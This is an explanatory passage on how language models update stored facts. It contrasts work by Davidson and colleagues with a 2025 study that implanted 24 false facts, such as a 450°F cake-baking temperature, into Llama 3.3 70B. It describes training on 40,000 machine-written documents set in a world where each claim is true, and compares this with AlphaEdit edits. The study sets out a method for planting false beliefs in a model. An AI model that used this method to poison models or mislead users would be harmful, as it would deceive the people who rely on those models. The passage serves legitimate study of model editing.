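The training data may explain the failures better than the layout of the network. Davidson and colleagues point out that their training data never included a sentence saying that the old cure was wrong. The loss didn't penalize the models for continuing to accept it, so even a network with one store for each fact might have kept both answers. Real updates usually leave out such corrections too. News of a new president, for example, seldom lists the older statements that are now false.

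In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) show how much a model can change when it is trained on richer data. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, including the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. In one method, a language model wrote documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the claim was true. They then trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. In another method, they split the claim and its background into single sentences and used AlphaEdit to edit these into Llama.

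AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a claim without the rest. After training on the documents, Llama usually applied the claim in tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, and it generally maintained the claim when another model argued against it. Slocum and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. For most of the claims, the classifier now labeled the implanted statement true and the original fact false, so training hadn't simply added the new answer alongside the old one.

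The comparison is uneven because 40,000 documents contain far more information than a set of single-sentence edits, and AlphaEdit wasn't designed for claims with many parts. But the researchers also compared the documents with paraphrases of the same background text and found that the variety of the documents was a key reason the claims spread to other questions. The network had the same architecture either way, so whether a change affects other answers depends heavily on the text used to train the model.

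Training on varied documents didn't remove every contradiction. One model was trained to treat gravity as weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square. It used this false law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it.

Davidson and colleagues' invented facts would allow a more direct test of the two explanations. Researchers could train the models on sentences, all in one format, saying that Hoibalbali no longer cures the disease, and then ask about the drug in other formats. If the models' answers reflected the change in every format, missing retractions would be enough to explain the multi-verse state. If the answers reflected it only in the training format, that would be evidence of separate stores, or at least of separate routes to one store.
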